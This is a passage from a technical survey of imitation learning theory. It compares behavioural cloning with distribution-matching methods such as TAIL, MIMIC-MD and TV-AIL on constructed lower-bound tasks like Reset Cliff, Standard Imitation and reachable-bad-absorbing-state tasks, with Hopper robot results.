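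The improvement comes from matching the expert's behaviour only in rare episodes, so sampling noise that would harm an ordinary matching learner has little effect. With 22 states, H = 100 and N = 10,000, the cloning bound is 22 points and the MIMIC-MD bound is 2.2, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm is hard to run as written because it minimises a polynomial of degree H in the policy's probabilities, and no efficient method is known for such problems in general. Rajaraman and colleagues show that an approximate minimum is enough, with the shortfall added to the bound, and that approximately correct transition rules also suffice.

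Swamy and colleagues turned the idea into a more practical method, replay estimation. The learner first trains a clone and runs it many times in the simulator to get a much less noisy estimate of what the expert does in familiar states. For episodes that leave those states, it uses the recordings. The learner then matches the combined estimate. In a task with continuous states, no state recurs exactly, so the method gives each state a score between 0 and 1 for how far the clone can be trusted there, instead of checking whether the state is in the data. The method improved performance on several simulated control tasks.

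#### How much room is left

The original task's transition rules reveal the expert's actions, so proving a lower bound for this setting requires a different task. In the sister task, every state is absorbing, so the agent stays where it starts. At each step, the expert's action earns a point and any other action earns nothing. Each rare start state again has probability 1/(N + 1). The expert's actions are chosen at random and don't affect the transition rules, so the rules reveal nothing about them.

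A learner that starts in an unseen state has to guess at every step, but it loses only one point for each wrong guess. With 20 rare states, N = 99 and two actions, 7.4% of episodes start in an unseen state, and the learner loses half its points on average in those episodes. The gap is therefore 0.37 for H = 10 and 3.7 for H = 100, compared with 1.8 and 75 on the original task. The missing mass is the same in both tasks, so the larger gaps on the original task come from redrawing the state and making errors fatal.

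The general lower bound from this task is of order |S|H/N, a factor of √H below MIMIC-MD's bound. Rajaraman and colleagues left open which of the two could be improved. Swamy and colleagues later described the H^(3/2) rate as optimal.

### Later versions of the task

Researchers still use the construction to prove what learners can't do, usually adapting it to the question. Viano and colleagues reused its rare start states in a proof about learning from recordings alone, but added states after them that the expert never visits, so their learner faces both kinds of gap in the data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a related design, in which the agent moves either to an absorbing state that can give a reward or to an absorbing fail state. This design yields lower limits on the number of demonstrations and the amount of practice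 a learner needs.

#### Several experts

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies how much one expert's data can help in imitating another. The experts pursue several objectives, such as speed and safety, and weigh them differently. Each expert's policy is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one.

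Merging two experts' data can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. In a one-state example, one expert always takes an action worth 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the other expert does the reverse. A clone trained on the merged data picks between these two actions at random and averages 0.5 on each objective. A third action, which neither expert uses, is worth 0.83 on both. The MA-BC algorithm therefore merges the data only for states where the data contain no disagreement between the experts, and otherwise trains a separate clone for each expert.

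To find the limits of this approach, they built a task from three copies of the 2020 construction: one shared block and a private block for each expert. In the first state, each expert takes its own action. Expert 1 then enters the shared block with probability p₁ and expert 2 with probability p₂; otherwise, each enters its private block. Every block has rare states and one common state. The right action earns a reward and redraws the state from the same block, while a wrong one leads to an absorbing state without reward. Recordings of either expert show the right actions in the shared block, but only an expert's own recordings cover its private block.

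Rewards here are discounted by a factor γ per step. If q is the probability of a wrong action at each step in a block that pays one point per step, the expected loss is

q / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq)).

With γ = 0.99, the expert earns 100 points in the block, and a learner with q = 0.001 earns 9.1 fewer. In an earlier version of the task, a rare state could cause an error only once per episode, so a learner with the same q would have lost about 0.1 points. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues added the redrawing to recover the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon.

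For small losses, their lower bound for imitating expert 1 is of order

C × (shared states) / (N(1 − γ)²) + (other states) / (N₁(1 − γ)²),

where N₁ is the amount of data from expert 1 and N the amount from both. C is a coverage ratio like the one in the first section, with the merged data in place of the expert's. It is the largest ratio, over shared states, of expert 1's visits to the average visits in the merged data. Suppose expert 1 supplies 100 data points and expert 2 supplies 900, with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.05. Then C is 5.3, and for the shared block the 1,000 points are worth only about 190 from expert 1. The other expert's data are plentiful but mostly about the wrong states. MA-BC's guarantee has the same form as this lower bound, and in 100 trials on the task itself, its advantage over separate clones grew as C fell.

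The squared horizon is consistent with the linear growth that Foster and colleagues found for experts that, like these, use one rule for all steps. Here N counts single state-action pairs, whereas elsewhere it counts whole episodes, each containing about 1/(1 − γ) pairs. If N counted episodes here too, the bound would grow only linearly with the effective horizon.

#### Several tasks

Zhang and colleagues use the sister task with absorbing states to compare imitation with planning. Their robot system learns a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to search for a good plan. In the theoretical part of the paper, |C| tasks share the same states and transition rules but have different rewards, and the imitation learner gets K demonstrations in total. The right actions are drawn at random, independently for each task, so a demonstration of one task doesn't help with another. The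 average gap is at least of order min(H, H|S||C|/K), so ten tasks with 990 demonstrations between them are as hard as one task with 99.

A planner avoids the factor |C| because what it learns about the transition rules applies to every task. It can also work out the reward for any task, and if it had to learn each reward function separately, it would face the same lower bound. This is its advantage over the imitation learner, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, could know the transition rules of the sister task perfectly and still do no better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planning makes better use of the same information.

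The number of tasks must also be very large before these bounds favour the planner. By their calculation, |C| has to exceed roughly H⁴|S||A|/g, where g is the acceptable gap. For a task with 10 steps, 21 states, two actions and an acceptable gap of one point, that is about 420,000 tasks. The planner's bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the planner may need far fewer tasks in practice, but the theorem alone gives little reason to prefer planning for a robot with a few dozen jobs.

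## Reset Cliff and Standard Imitation: a matched pair of test tasks

In experiments on simulated robots, distribution matching usually does better than behavioural cloning, although worst-case bounds seem to favour cloning over ordinary matching. To bring the imitation gap down to g points, cloning needs at most about H²|S|/g demonstrations, whereas ordinary matching may need H²|S|/g². For a gap of 0.1 points, the bound for matching is ten times as large. In *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*, Xu, Li and Yu (2021) looked for the reason for this mismatch by turning two of Rajaraman and colleagues' proof constructions into tasks that a computer can run.

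### The two tasks

Reset Cliff is the sudden-death task with rare states, in which any wrong action leads to an absorbing bad state. It keeps the proof's start distribution, which gives each rare state a probability of 1/(N + 1).

Standard Imitation is based on the companion task, in which every state is absorbing and only the expert's action earns a reward. Xu and colleagues changed the start distribution so that an episode is equally likely to start in any state, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

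Standard Imitation acts as a control because the learner's actions don't affect which state comes next. At every step, a good policy and a bad one are equally likely to be in any given state. Each mistake loses only one point, so errors can't compound.

The remaining difficulty is estimating how often the expert visits each state. With 500 equally likely states, the expert is in each one 0.2% of the time. But in 300 demonstrations, some states turn up three times and more than half never appear. A learner that matches the observed frequencies therefore fits this sampling noise as if it were the expert's behaviour.

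### Reading an exponent from a slope

Suppose a method needs N = H^a |S| / g^b demonstrations to reach a gap of g, leaving out constant factors. Solving for g and taking logarithms gives

log g = (a/b) log H − (1/b) log N + (1/b) log |S|.

If both axes of a plot are logarithmic, the gap therefore follows a straight line. Its slope is a/b when H varies and −1/b when N varies. The known bounds predict these slopes:

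| Method | Slope against H | Slope against N |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2 | −1 |
| Ordinary matching (FEM, GTAL, OAL) | 1 | −1/2 |
| TAIL | 3/2 | −1 |

These slopes come from upper bounds, so a method shows them only on tasks where it does as badly as the bound allows. A shallower slope on another task doesn't disprove the bound.

The line also bends once the gap gets close to its maximum of H. For Reset Cliff with 20 states, five actions and 100 demonstrations, the walkway formula gives cloning a slope of about 1.5 between H = 10 and H = 100, but only 1.1 between H = 100 and H = 1,000, because by then the learner nearly always fails early. An experimenter might conclude from that plot that the gap grows linearly. Xu and colleagues avoided this by using 5,000 demonstrations for this test, which keeps failures rare.

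### The methods

Xu and colleagues gave every learner the exact transition rules and ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. In unseen states, the cloned policy picks an action at random.

FEM (feature expectation matching), GTAL (game-theoretic apprenticeship learning) and OAL (online apprenticeship learning) are distribution-matching methods. All three estimate the expert's frequencies by plain counting, but they differ in how they measure the mismatch and update the policy.

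TAIL (transition-aware adversarial imitation learning) is the paper's own method. Like MIMIC-MD, it splits the data in half and counts only the episodes that leave the states recorded in the first half. For all other episodes, it calculates the expert's frequencies exactly from the transition rules. It then looks for a policy that matches the estimate:

1. It gives each combination of state, action and time step a weight between −1 and 1, and finds the best policy for a reward equal to these weights.
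2. It raises the weights where the expert's estimated frequency is higher than the learner's and lowers them where it is lower.
3. After many rounds, it averages the visits of all the policies it has found and derives the final policy from that average.

A two-step version of Reset Cliff shows the benefit of the better estimate. The expert is in a certain state 1% of the time. Two of 100 demonstrations happen to start there, so plain counting gives 2% for the first step. If the first half of the data contains one of these starts, TAIL has the expert's action there and gets the correct 1% from the transition rules. At the second step, the state appears once, in the other half, and TAIL estimates one in 50, or 2%. TAIL's total error is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for plain counting.

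TAIL also drops MIMIC-MD's requirement that the policy copy the expert in recorded states, which makes the search much less computationally demanding. A later version of MIMIC-MD uses linear programming, but its memory use grows with |S|²|A|²H², whereas TAIL's grows with |S||A|H. With 20 states, five actions and 100 steps, these expressions come to 100 million and 10,000. Xu and colleagues had to leave MIMIC-MD out of the comparison because it ran out of memory on a 128-gigabyte machine at horizons of 100 or more.

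### Results on Reset Cliff

Xu and colleagues used 20 states, five actions and 5,000 demonstrations, and found that cloning's gap grew quadratically as they increased the horizon from 10 to 1,000 steps. The walkway formula predicts this growth. A cloned policy meets an unseen state at about 0.13% of steps and guesses wrong four times in five, so its error rate is about 0.1%. The expected gap is 0.058 points for H = 10, 5.2 for H = 100 and 384 for H = 1,000, which gives log-log slopes of 1.95 and 1.87.

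The matching methods avoided this growth, since for them a fall counts as a mismatch at every later step.

A second test used five states, five steps and between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations. All the methods had slopes of about −1 against N. This agrees with the bound for cloning, but FEM, GTAL and OAL did better than their worst-case slope of −1/2. Reset Cliff is therefore close to the worst case for cloning but far from it for the matching methods.

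Xu and colleagues also tested a version of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the best-known adversarial method. They replaced its trained discriminator with the exact optimal one, because the usual alternating updates may not converge. This version's slopes were similar to those of FEM and GTAL, as expected, since it also relies on plain counting.

### Results on Standard Imitation

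With 500 states, five actions and 300 demonstrations, every method's gap grew linearly with the horizon, including behavioural cloning's. This confirms that the control works, because cloning's quadratic growth disappears when errors can't affect which states the agent visits later.

Xu and colleagues then fixed the horizon at 10 and varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000. The gaps for FEM, GTAL and OAL had slopes of about −1/2, so their bound is tight on this task. The gaps for TAIL and cloning shrank substantially faster.

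#### A wrong action in a recorded state

The slope of −1/2 comes from errors that a cloned policy would never make. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step task that has two equally likely states. Of ten demonstrations, four start in s1 and six in s2, and all ten contain the expert's action.

The learner minimises the sum of the absolute differences between its own frequencies and those in the data. If it always copies the expert, it is off by 0.1 in each state, for a total of 0.2. If it instead takes the wrong action in s1 one time in five, it takes the right action there in 40% of all episodes, as in the data. The wrong action adds 0.1 to the mismatch and s2 still adds 0.1, so the total is again 0.2. The two policies therefore score equally, although the second loses 0.1 points per episode and the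 data contain the right action for s1 four times.

With other measures, taking the wrong action can give a better match than copying the expert. FEM uses Euclidean distance, so it minimises the sum of squared differences. Copying the expert gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while taking the wrong action in s1 one time in ten gives 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.015.

For the sum of absolute differences, Xu and colleagues prove that the worst of the equally good policies loses half the total error in the estimated frequencies. With |S| equally likely states, that error is of order √(|S|/N) at each step. The gap is therefore of order H√(|S|/N), matching the observed slope of −1/2.

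Their lower bound assumes that the learner picks at random among the equally good policies. Breaking ties in favour of recorded actions would remove the loss in every recorded state, and MIMIC-MD does this for half of its data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* points out that the bound applies only to this matching method. Xu and colleagues expect the failure to be rare in practice, since few real tasks consist of isolated states.

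#### Why cloning and TAIL do so well

The expected gaps on Standard Imitation follow from the task's design. The table uses the experiment's 500 states, five actions and ten steps. It assumes that both matching methods perfectly minimise the sum of absolute differences and break ties in the least favourable way.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching with plain counts | Matching with TAIL's estimate |
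|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.89 | below 0.0001 |

Cloning loses reward only in states that no demonstration contains, and with 10,000 demonstrations there is almost never such a state. Matching with plain counts still loses nearly a tenth of the reward, because the counts remain slightly inaccurate in states the learner has seen about 20 times.

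TAIL's estimate removes this error for most states. Once a state appears in the first half of the data, the transition rules and start distribution give its frequency as exactly 1 in 500. Only states missing from that half still need counting, and these soon become rare.

The predicted gaps for cloning and TAIL on this task fall exponentially once most states are in the data, so a single slope describes them poorly. The value of −1 for TAIL is its worst-case rate, and Xu and colleagues didn't report it as a measurement on this task.

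### How well matched the tasks are

The horizon curves provide the cleaner evidence because N and the start distribution stay fixed along each curve, and only the episode length changes.

The curves against N are harder to interpret because Reset Cliff's start distribution depends on N, so each point on a curve belongs to a different task. In the five-state test, cloning's expected gap falls from 0.13 points with 100 demonstrations to 0.0013 with 10,000, the factor of 100 that a slope of −1 implies. But the rare states are also about 100 times rarer in the second task. The slope, like the bound, therefore doesn't measure how much the gap would shrink with more data on a fixed task.

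The changing start distribution also affects the comparison between the tasks. A state with probability 1/(N + 1) appears about once in N demonstrations, so plain counting underestimates its frequency by about 0.37/N on average. Summed over the rare states, the error is of order |S|/N, a slope of −1. With equally likely states, it is about 0.4√(|S|/N), a slope of −1/2. The difference between the two slopes for FEM, GTAL and OAL could therefore come largely from the start distributions rather than the absorbing states.

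Swapping the start distributions of Reset Cliff and Standard Imitation would separate the two explanations. The published experiments also used different numbers of states and demonstrations for the two tasks, so the tasks match more in concept than in settings.

Another limitation is that the expert's action has the same label in every state and at every step. In the original proof, the designer draws the actions at random. This difference doesn't affect the learners in these experiments, because they store a separate entry for each state and time step. But a neural network might learn from a single demonstration to always choose that action, which would solve both tasks. Anyone testing such a learner would need to shuffle the labels.

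Even with these limitations, the pair explains the puzzle about the bounds. Cloning's bound describes tasks like Reset Cliff, and the bound for ordinary matching describes tasks like Standard Imitation. Each is the kind of task that suits the method least, so comparing the bounds can't predict which method will do better on a particular task. Simulated robot tasks resemble Reset Cliff in that a wrong move can end the episode, which fits matching's advantage on them.

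Neither task is the worst case for TAIL, so Xu and colleagues used another task from the proof literature to check its predicted slope of 3/2 against the horizon H. This task has three states. From either outer state, the agent moves to the middle state with probability 1/N per step. In the middle state, the expert's action leads to one outer state and the alternative action leads to the other. TAIL's slopes were about 3/2 against H and −1 against N. GTAL performed similarly, although its general bound is worse.

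### When the learner has to discover the transition rules

In most applications, nobody can give the learner exact transition rules, so it has to practise. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used Reset Cliff to test MB-TAIL, a model-based version of TAIL. During practice, MB-TAIL runs a policy cloned from half of the demonstrations to estimate what the expert does in familiar states. It also explores the task without any reward to learn a model of the transition rules accurate enough to evaluate any policy. It then searches inside the model for a policy that matches the expert.

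The test had 20 states, five actions, 20 steps and 100 demonstrations, with 20 random seeds. According to *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)*, MB-TAIL used 20% of its practice episodes for the cloned policy and 80% for exploration. With more than 500 practice episodes, it had a smaller gap than FEM and GTAL. It also beat OAL, the only other method that used practice episodes, when both had the same number.

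The comparison with OAL is more informative than those with FEM and GTAL, which had to estimate the transition rules from demonstrations containing only the expert's actions. They therefore had no data on where a wrong action leads, which is the most important thing to know on Reset Cliff. However, the experimenters tested a modified version of OAL. The algorithm explores by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the bonus in its theory was too large to be practical, so they used one more than 170 times smaller. OAL's published guarantee doesn't cover this version.

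The experiment also doesn't test the bound on practice. Xu and colleagues prove that MB-TAIL needs at most about H³|S|²|A|/g² practice episodes. For a gap of one point on this task, that is 16 million, but the experiment used at most 2,000. The bound may be very loose here, because Reset Cliff is probably not hard to explore.

The 2021 paper had already reported an earlier version of this test on both tasks. MB-TAIL beat cloning on Reset Cliff, but cloning could be better on Standard Imitation. The settings explain much of this difference. On Reset Cliff, a cloned policy should lose about 8 of 20 points, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The Standard Imitation test had 100 states and 400 demonstrations, so a cloned policy should lose only about 0.14 of 10 points. Any error in a learned model could easily cause a larger loss.

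*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* studies a similar model-based method, MB-AIL, whose guarantees depend on how much the total reward varies between episodes. MB-AIL considers every transition model that fits its practice data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the one that predicts the most reward. This leads it to explore actions whose effects are still uncertain. In experiments, a practical version needed no more data than existing methods, and sometimes less.

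Reset Cliff and Standard Imitation can't test how these guarantees depend on the expert's variance, because the expert earns exactly H points in every episode of both tasks, so its variance is zero. The paper's lower bounds come instead from the fail-state variant mentioned earlier. The lower bound on practice contains the factor e^(−N), which is already below 0.0001 with ten demonstrations. It therefore limits only learners with very few demonstrations, and leaves open how much practice a learner needs when it has more demonstrations.

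## Reachable bad states as a model of a falling robot

On simulated robots, distribution matching often works with only one demonstration, which the bounds discussed so far don't explain. Ordinary matching has a worst-case gap of order H√(|S|/N). With a single demonstration, this bound is more than H, the most a learner can lose, so it guarantees nothing. In 2022, Xu and colleagues defined a class of tasks modelled on a robot that falls over, and proved a much tighter bound for it.

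### The robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. At each step, the learner sets the torque at each of the robot's three joints. According to *Hopper*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of the current version, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. It ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The robot earns a point for each step it stays up, and more for moving forward.

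Xu and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded one demonstration. They compared behavioural cloning with TV-AIL, a matching method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between the learner's frequencies and those in the data. The table gives their 2022 results, averaged over five runs. A negative gap means the learner did slightly better than the expert.

| Horizon H | Expert's reward | Cloning's gap | Share lost by cloning | TV-AIL's gap |
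|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 1% | 16 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | 37% | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 79% | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | 96% | −32 |

More demonstrations helped cloning only slowly. With ten of them and H = 1,000, the cloned policy still lost 1,397 points.

### The class of tasks

Xu and colleagues call their tasks RBAS MDPs, for "reachable bad absorbing states". Such a task meets these conditions:

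- Every state is either good or bad.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns one point and any other action earns nothing. In a bad state, no action earns anything.
- At every step, the expert's action can lead from any good state to every good state, each with a probability above zero.
- Any other action leads from a good state to a bad one.
- No action leads from a bad state to a good one.

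The proof also relies on the expert never entering a bad state. In the analogy with Hopper, the robot is upright in the good states, and a wrong action makes it fall.

Rajaraman and colleagues' task with rare states meets all these conditions, so cloning's worst-case gap on RBAS tasks still grows as |S|H²/N until it levels off near H.

### A three-state example

The smallest example lasts two steps and has two good states, s1 and s2, and one bad state, b. An episode starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability. The expert's action leads to s1 or s2, again with equal probability, and the other action leads to b.

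The learner has two demonstrations. One stays in s1, and the other goes from s1 to s2. Both good states therefore appear at step 2, but s2 is unseen at step 1.

A cloned policy copies the expert in s1 and picks an action at random in s2. Half of all episodes start in s2, and the policy errs in half of those, so it errs at step 1 with probability 0.25. Each error loses both points, which gives an imitation gap of 0.5.

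For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of taking the expert's action in s2 at step 1, and suppose the learner copies the expert everywhere else. (The full proof shows that it does.) The mismatch at step 1 doesn't depend on β:

- In s1, the learner takes the expert's action in half of all episodes, whereas the data show it in all of them. This adds 0.5.
- In s2, the learner's visits add up to 0.5 whichever action it takes, and the data contain none. This adds another 0.5.

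At step 2, the learner is in s1 with probability 0.25(1 + β), in s2 with the same probability, and in b with probability 0.5(1 − β). The frequencies in the data are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mismatch is therefore

2 × |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β) = 1 − β.

The total over both steps is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. TV-AIL therefore takes the expert's action in s2, although no demonstration shows what the expert does there at step 1.

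| β | Mismatch at step 1 | Mismatch at step 2 | Total | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (cloning) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (TV-AIL) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even the best policy has a mismatch of 1, because two demonstrations can't give the right frequencies for step 1. This sampling error is the same for every β, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

### Why a state the expert avoids is informative

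The bad state b is off-support, like the ditch on the walkway. Here, though, the learner can use the expert's absence from b as evidence that b should be avoided, as long as it has information about which actions lead there. A cloned policy lacks that information, so it can't use this evidence.

However, absence from the data is not enough on its own. Suppose the learner has only the first demonstration, which stays in s1, so neither s2 nor b appears at step 2. Taking the expert's action in s2 at step 1 moves some probability from b to s1 and some from b to s2. Only the part that moves to s1 improves the match, because s2 is also missing from the data. The mismatch therefore falls half as fast as β rises, but its minimum is still at β = 1.

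This can be put more generally. Suppose the learner adds a small probability δ of a wrong action at some step. At a later step, it is then in b more often by δ, and in the good states less often by δ in total. Let q be the share of those lost visits that would have gone to states the learner doesn't already visit too often, compared with the data. Losing these visits makes the match worse, while losing the others makes it better. The mismatch at the later step changes by

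δ + qδ − (1 − q)δ = 2qδ.

If q is above zero, the wrong action makes the match worse. In the example, q is 1 with both demonstrations and 1/2 with only the first.

This is why the expert's action must be able to reach every good state. The frequencies in the data add up to 1, so at every step there is at least one good state that the learner doesn't visit too often. If the expert's action can lead there, q can't be zero.

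### From two steps to any number

Xu and colleagues extend the argument to longer tasks by working backwards from the end.

1. They start at step H − 1, the last one with a step after it. Looking only at the mismatch at step H − 1 itself, the expert's action is always among the best choices, though other choices may be equally good.
2. They then look at the mismatch at step H. A wrong action at step H − 1 always increases it, which breaks the tie in favour of the expert's action.
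3. They move back one step and repeat the argument, now knowing that the learner acts correctly at every step from there to H − 1. They continue until they reach step 1.

Even with one demonstration, TV-AIL therefore takes the expert's action in every good state during the first H − 1 steps, including states that no demonstration contains.

At step H, there is no later mismatch to break ties, so the learner may still choose wrongly. By then it can lose only one point. The expected gap is at most

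min(1, 2√((|S| − 1)/N)),

which doesn't depend on H. With 20 states, the second term drops below 1 only after 76 demonstrations. Before that, the guarantee is simply that the learner loses no more than one point.

Two small changes remove most of this remaining loss. The learner can match the expert's states for one extra step, so that step H is also followed by another step. It can also use a cloned policy only at step H, which reduces the bound to order |S|/N.

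#### Approximate solutions

These results assume that the learner finds the best possible match. The problem isn't convex in the policy, but linear programming over the visit frequencies can solve it exactly.

For a policy whose mismatch is ε above the minimum, Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term of 8ε/c, where c is the smallest probability, over all pairs of good states and all pairs of steps, of getting from one state to the other after taking the expert's action. For the expert on a task with 19 equally likely good states, c is 1/19. But for a policy that errs at 1% of steps, c is about 2 in a million when H = 1,000, because the robot has usually fallen long before the end. The bound is then useless unless ε is tiny. In their experiments, ε/c stayed at about 0.43 for horizons from 100 to 2,000, so the policies they found didn't have this problem. They leave open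 why gradient-based search finds such good solutions.

### One demonstration and a thousand steps

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues used an RBAS task with 19 equally likely good states, one bad state and two actions. They ran each method 20 times. The table compares their 2022 measurements for H = 1,000 with a calculation by hand:

| Demonstrations | Missing mass | Cloning's gap, by hand | Cloning's gap, measured | TV-AIL's gap, measured |
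|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 998.89 | 998.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 998.52 | 998.57 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.685 | 998.08 | 998.12 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 997.57 | 997.60 | 0.55 |

One demonstration shows one of the 19 good states at each step, so the missing mass is 18/19. In an unseen state, the cloned policy guesses between two actions and is wrong half the time. Its error rate is therefore 9/19 per step. The average number of correct actions before the first error is (10/19)/(9/19), or 1.11, and the policy earns nothing afterwards. With H = 1,000, the gap is 998.89.

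The cloned policy's total stayed at about 1.11 points however long the episode lasted, so its measured gap grew from 98.89 for H = 100 to 1,998.88 for H = 2,000. TV-AIL's gap stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 over the same range.

TV-AIL did this well with very poor estimates of the expert's frequencies. At each step, the estimate from the data put all the probability on one state instead of spreading it over 19, an error of 1.89 out of a possible 2. The usual analysis of matching methods bounds the gap by twice the total of these errors, which is 3,789 points for H = 1,000, although a learner on this task can lose at most 1,000.

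The remaining 0.71 points are roughly the loss expected from the last step. With one demonstration, 18 of the 19 good states are unrecorded at that step, and both actions give an equally good match in them. A learner that always chose wrongly in those states would lose 0.95 points, and one that guessed would lose 0.47. Three other matching methods also had gaps that didn't grow with the horizon, of about 0.58 for FEM, 0.8 for GTAL and 0.95 for GAIL. These gaps probably differ mainly because the methods' searches break ties differently at the last step.

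With enough data, cloning overtakes plain TV-AIL. With 300 demonstrations on this task, a cloned policy should lose only about 0.02 points, while TV-AIL could still lose about 0.1 at the last step if it breaks ties badly. Xu and colleagues use the general bounds to put the crossover at about |S|H⁴ demonstrations, or 20 trillion for this task, but those bounds describe the worst task for each N.

### What the cloned policy lacked

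The figures 998.87 and 0.71 come from methods that had different information. In the experiment with 20 states, TV-AIL was given the exact transition rules and the cloned policy wasn't. As on Rajaraman and colleagues' task, a learner could use those rules to identify the expert's action without matching frequencies, because only that action can lead to a state recorded at the next step. One demonstration would therefore be enough for the first H − 1 steps.

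On Hopper, TV-AIL had to practise instead, and the horizon-free bound doesn't cover this practice. For tasks with a fixed horizon H, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists upper limits on practice that grow as the third or fourth power of H, so "independent of the horizon" doesn't describe everything that learning requires.

Storing a separate action for each state at each step also handicapped cloning, because the expert in this experiment follows the same rule at every step. With one table of actions for all steps, the single demonstration would almost certainly have covered all 19 good states, and the expected gap would have been nearly zero.

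Foster and colleagues analyse this case, and their experiments support their analysis. They cloned an expert on the two-legged robot Walker2d, with horizons from 50 to 500. After they scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon, the gap between the clone and the expert was largely independent of the horizon. They also built a driving task in which a car moves forward one square at a time and enters an absorbing state if it hits an obstacle. In this task, the gap increased only slightly with the horizon, and they attribute the increase to longer tasks needing a more complex policy. An absorbing bad state therefore doesn't by itself make cloning fail on long tasks.

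### Dropping the conditions

The horizon-free bound depends on the structure of the task. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that the worst-case gap grows as H^(3/2)/N even for learners that know the transition rules. Variations on the task with 19 good states, each with H = 1,000 and a single demonstration, show what each condition contributes.

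#### Some good states are out of reach

Suppose the good states form two groups, one of nine and one of ten, and the expert's action never leads from one to the other. If the demonstration starts in the group of nine, the data contain no state from the group of ten. An episode that starts in the group of ten then matches the data equally badly whether the robot stays up or falls. A learner that breaks this tie at random soon falls and loses almost all its points in 10/19 of episodes, which produces a gap of about 526.

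The learner here can identify exactly which action leads to b, a state the expert has never visited. But the data also contain no visit by the expert to the group of ten. A single demonstration starting in that group would solve this problem.

#### The expert sometimes falls

Now suppose the expert's action also has a very small chance of leading to b. If the expert falls at step 10 of the only demonstration, b is the only recorded state from then on. The learner best matches the recorded states by falling at the same time, which loses about 990 points. A cloned policy wouldn't learn to copy the fall, since it copies actions and not their results.

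#### A wrong action is harmless to later steps

Suppose a third action earns nothing but leads to the same next states as the expert's action. Matching can't distinguish these two actions in an unseen state. If the learner chooses between them at random, it loses half a point on average at each such step, or about 474 points over the episode.

Xu and colleagues point out that having several safe actions causes no difficulty if the reward depends only on the state, because the learner then doesn't need to know which of them the expert prefers. Standard Imitation is an extreme case because its states are isolated and absorbing, so no action affects later states. TV-AIL lost 990 of 2,000 points there with one demonstration and 100 states.

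#### The bad state has an exit

Even if b led back to a random good state after one step, a wrong action would worsen the match at the next step, so TV-AIL would still avoid that action.

However, an exit can cause trouble if it leads to a particular state. Suppose b always leads to s1, and the demonstration is in s1 at step 12. By falling at step 10, the learner can ensure it is in s1 at step 12, where the expert would be only one time in 19. For each unit of probability, this reduces the mismatch at step 12 by 36/19 and increases it at step 11 by only 2/19. In states that are unseen at step 10, the learner therefore matches the demonstration better by choosing to fall, although it loses two points each time.

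### How well Hopper fits

On both RBAS and Hopper, cloning does very badly on long episodes and matching doesn't, which is the similarity that matters most to Xu and colleagues. At H = 100, though, the cloned policy lost 99% of the expert's reward on the RBAS task but 1% on Hopper, where it lost less than TV-AIL did. A neural network can apply what it has learned in one pose to a similar pose at another step, which the table of separate entries can't do.

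The cloned Hopper policies also earned less at longer horizons, which the model doesn't predict. Subtracting the gaps from the expert's rewards gives totals of about 962 points with H = 500, 659 with H = 1,000 and 256 with H = 2,000. On an RBAS task, a longer episode can't reduce the clone's total. Running the same Hopper policy for longer should hardly reduce it either, since the robot earns points until it falls. The policies trained for longer horizons must therefore have been worse, and something other than compounding error contributed to the growing gap.

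The robot is also far from meeting some of the conditions. In the version that the Farama Foundation documents, each step lasts 0.008 seconds. One slightly wrong torque over such a short time is unlikely to make the robot fall, and the expert may be able to correct it. The expert's action cannot take the robot from any upright pose to every other, because the body barely moves in one step. The robot starts each episode in nearly the same pose, with random changes of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity, whereas the RBAS experiment drew its starting state from all 19 good states.

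A fall in Hopper normally ends the episode instead of leaving the robot in a bad state. The documentation for the `imitation` library warns that such endings can give the learner information about the reward.

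## A task with both a recoverable and an unrecoverable failure state

Failures on Cliff are permanent, whereas on Loop the expert could recover from one in a single step. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) introduces a task with both kinds of failure. A learner does best on this task if it starts from demonstrations and then asks the expert a few questions.

### The construction

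Li and Zhang compare the task to driving along the edge of a cliff. It has four groups of states:

- E contains N₀ "edge" states, where the expert spends most of its time.
- E′ contains N₁ "slope" states, on safe ground beside the edge. There are many of them, and each is rare.
- b is the bottom of the cliff, an absorbing bad state.
- b′ is a rest area, which the agent can leave only by taking one particular action.

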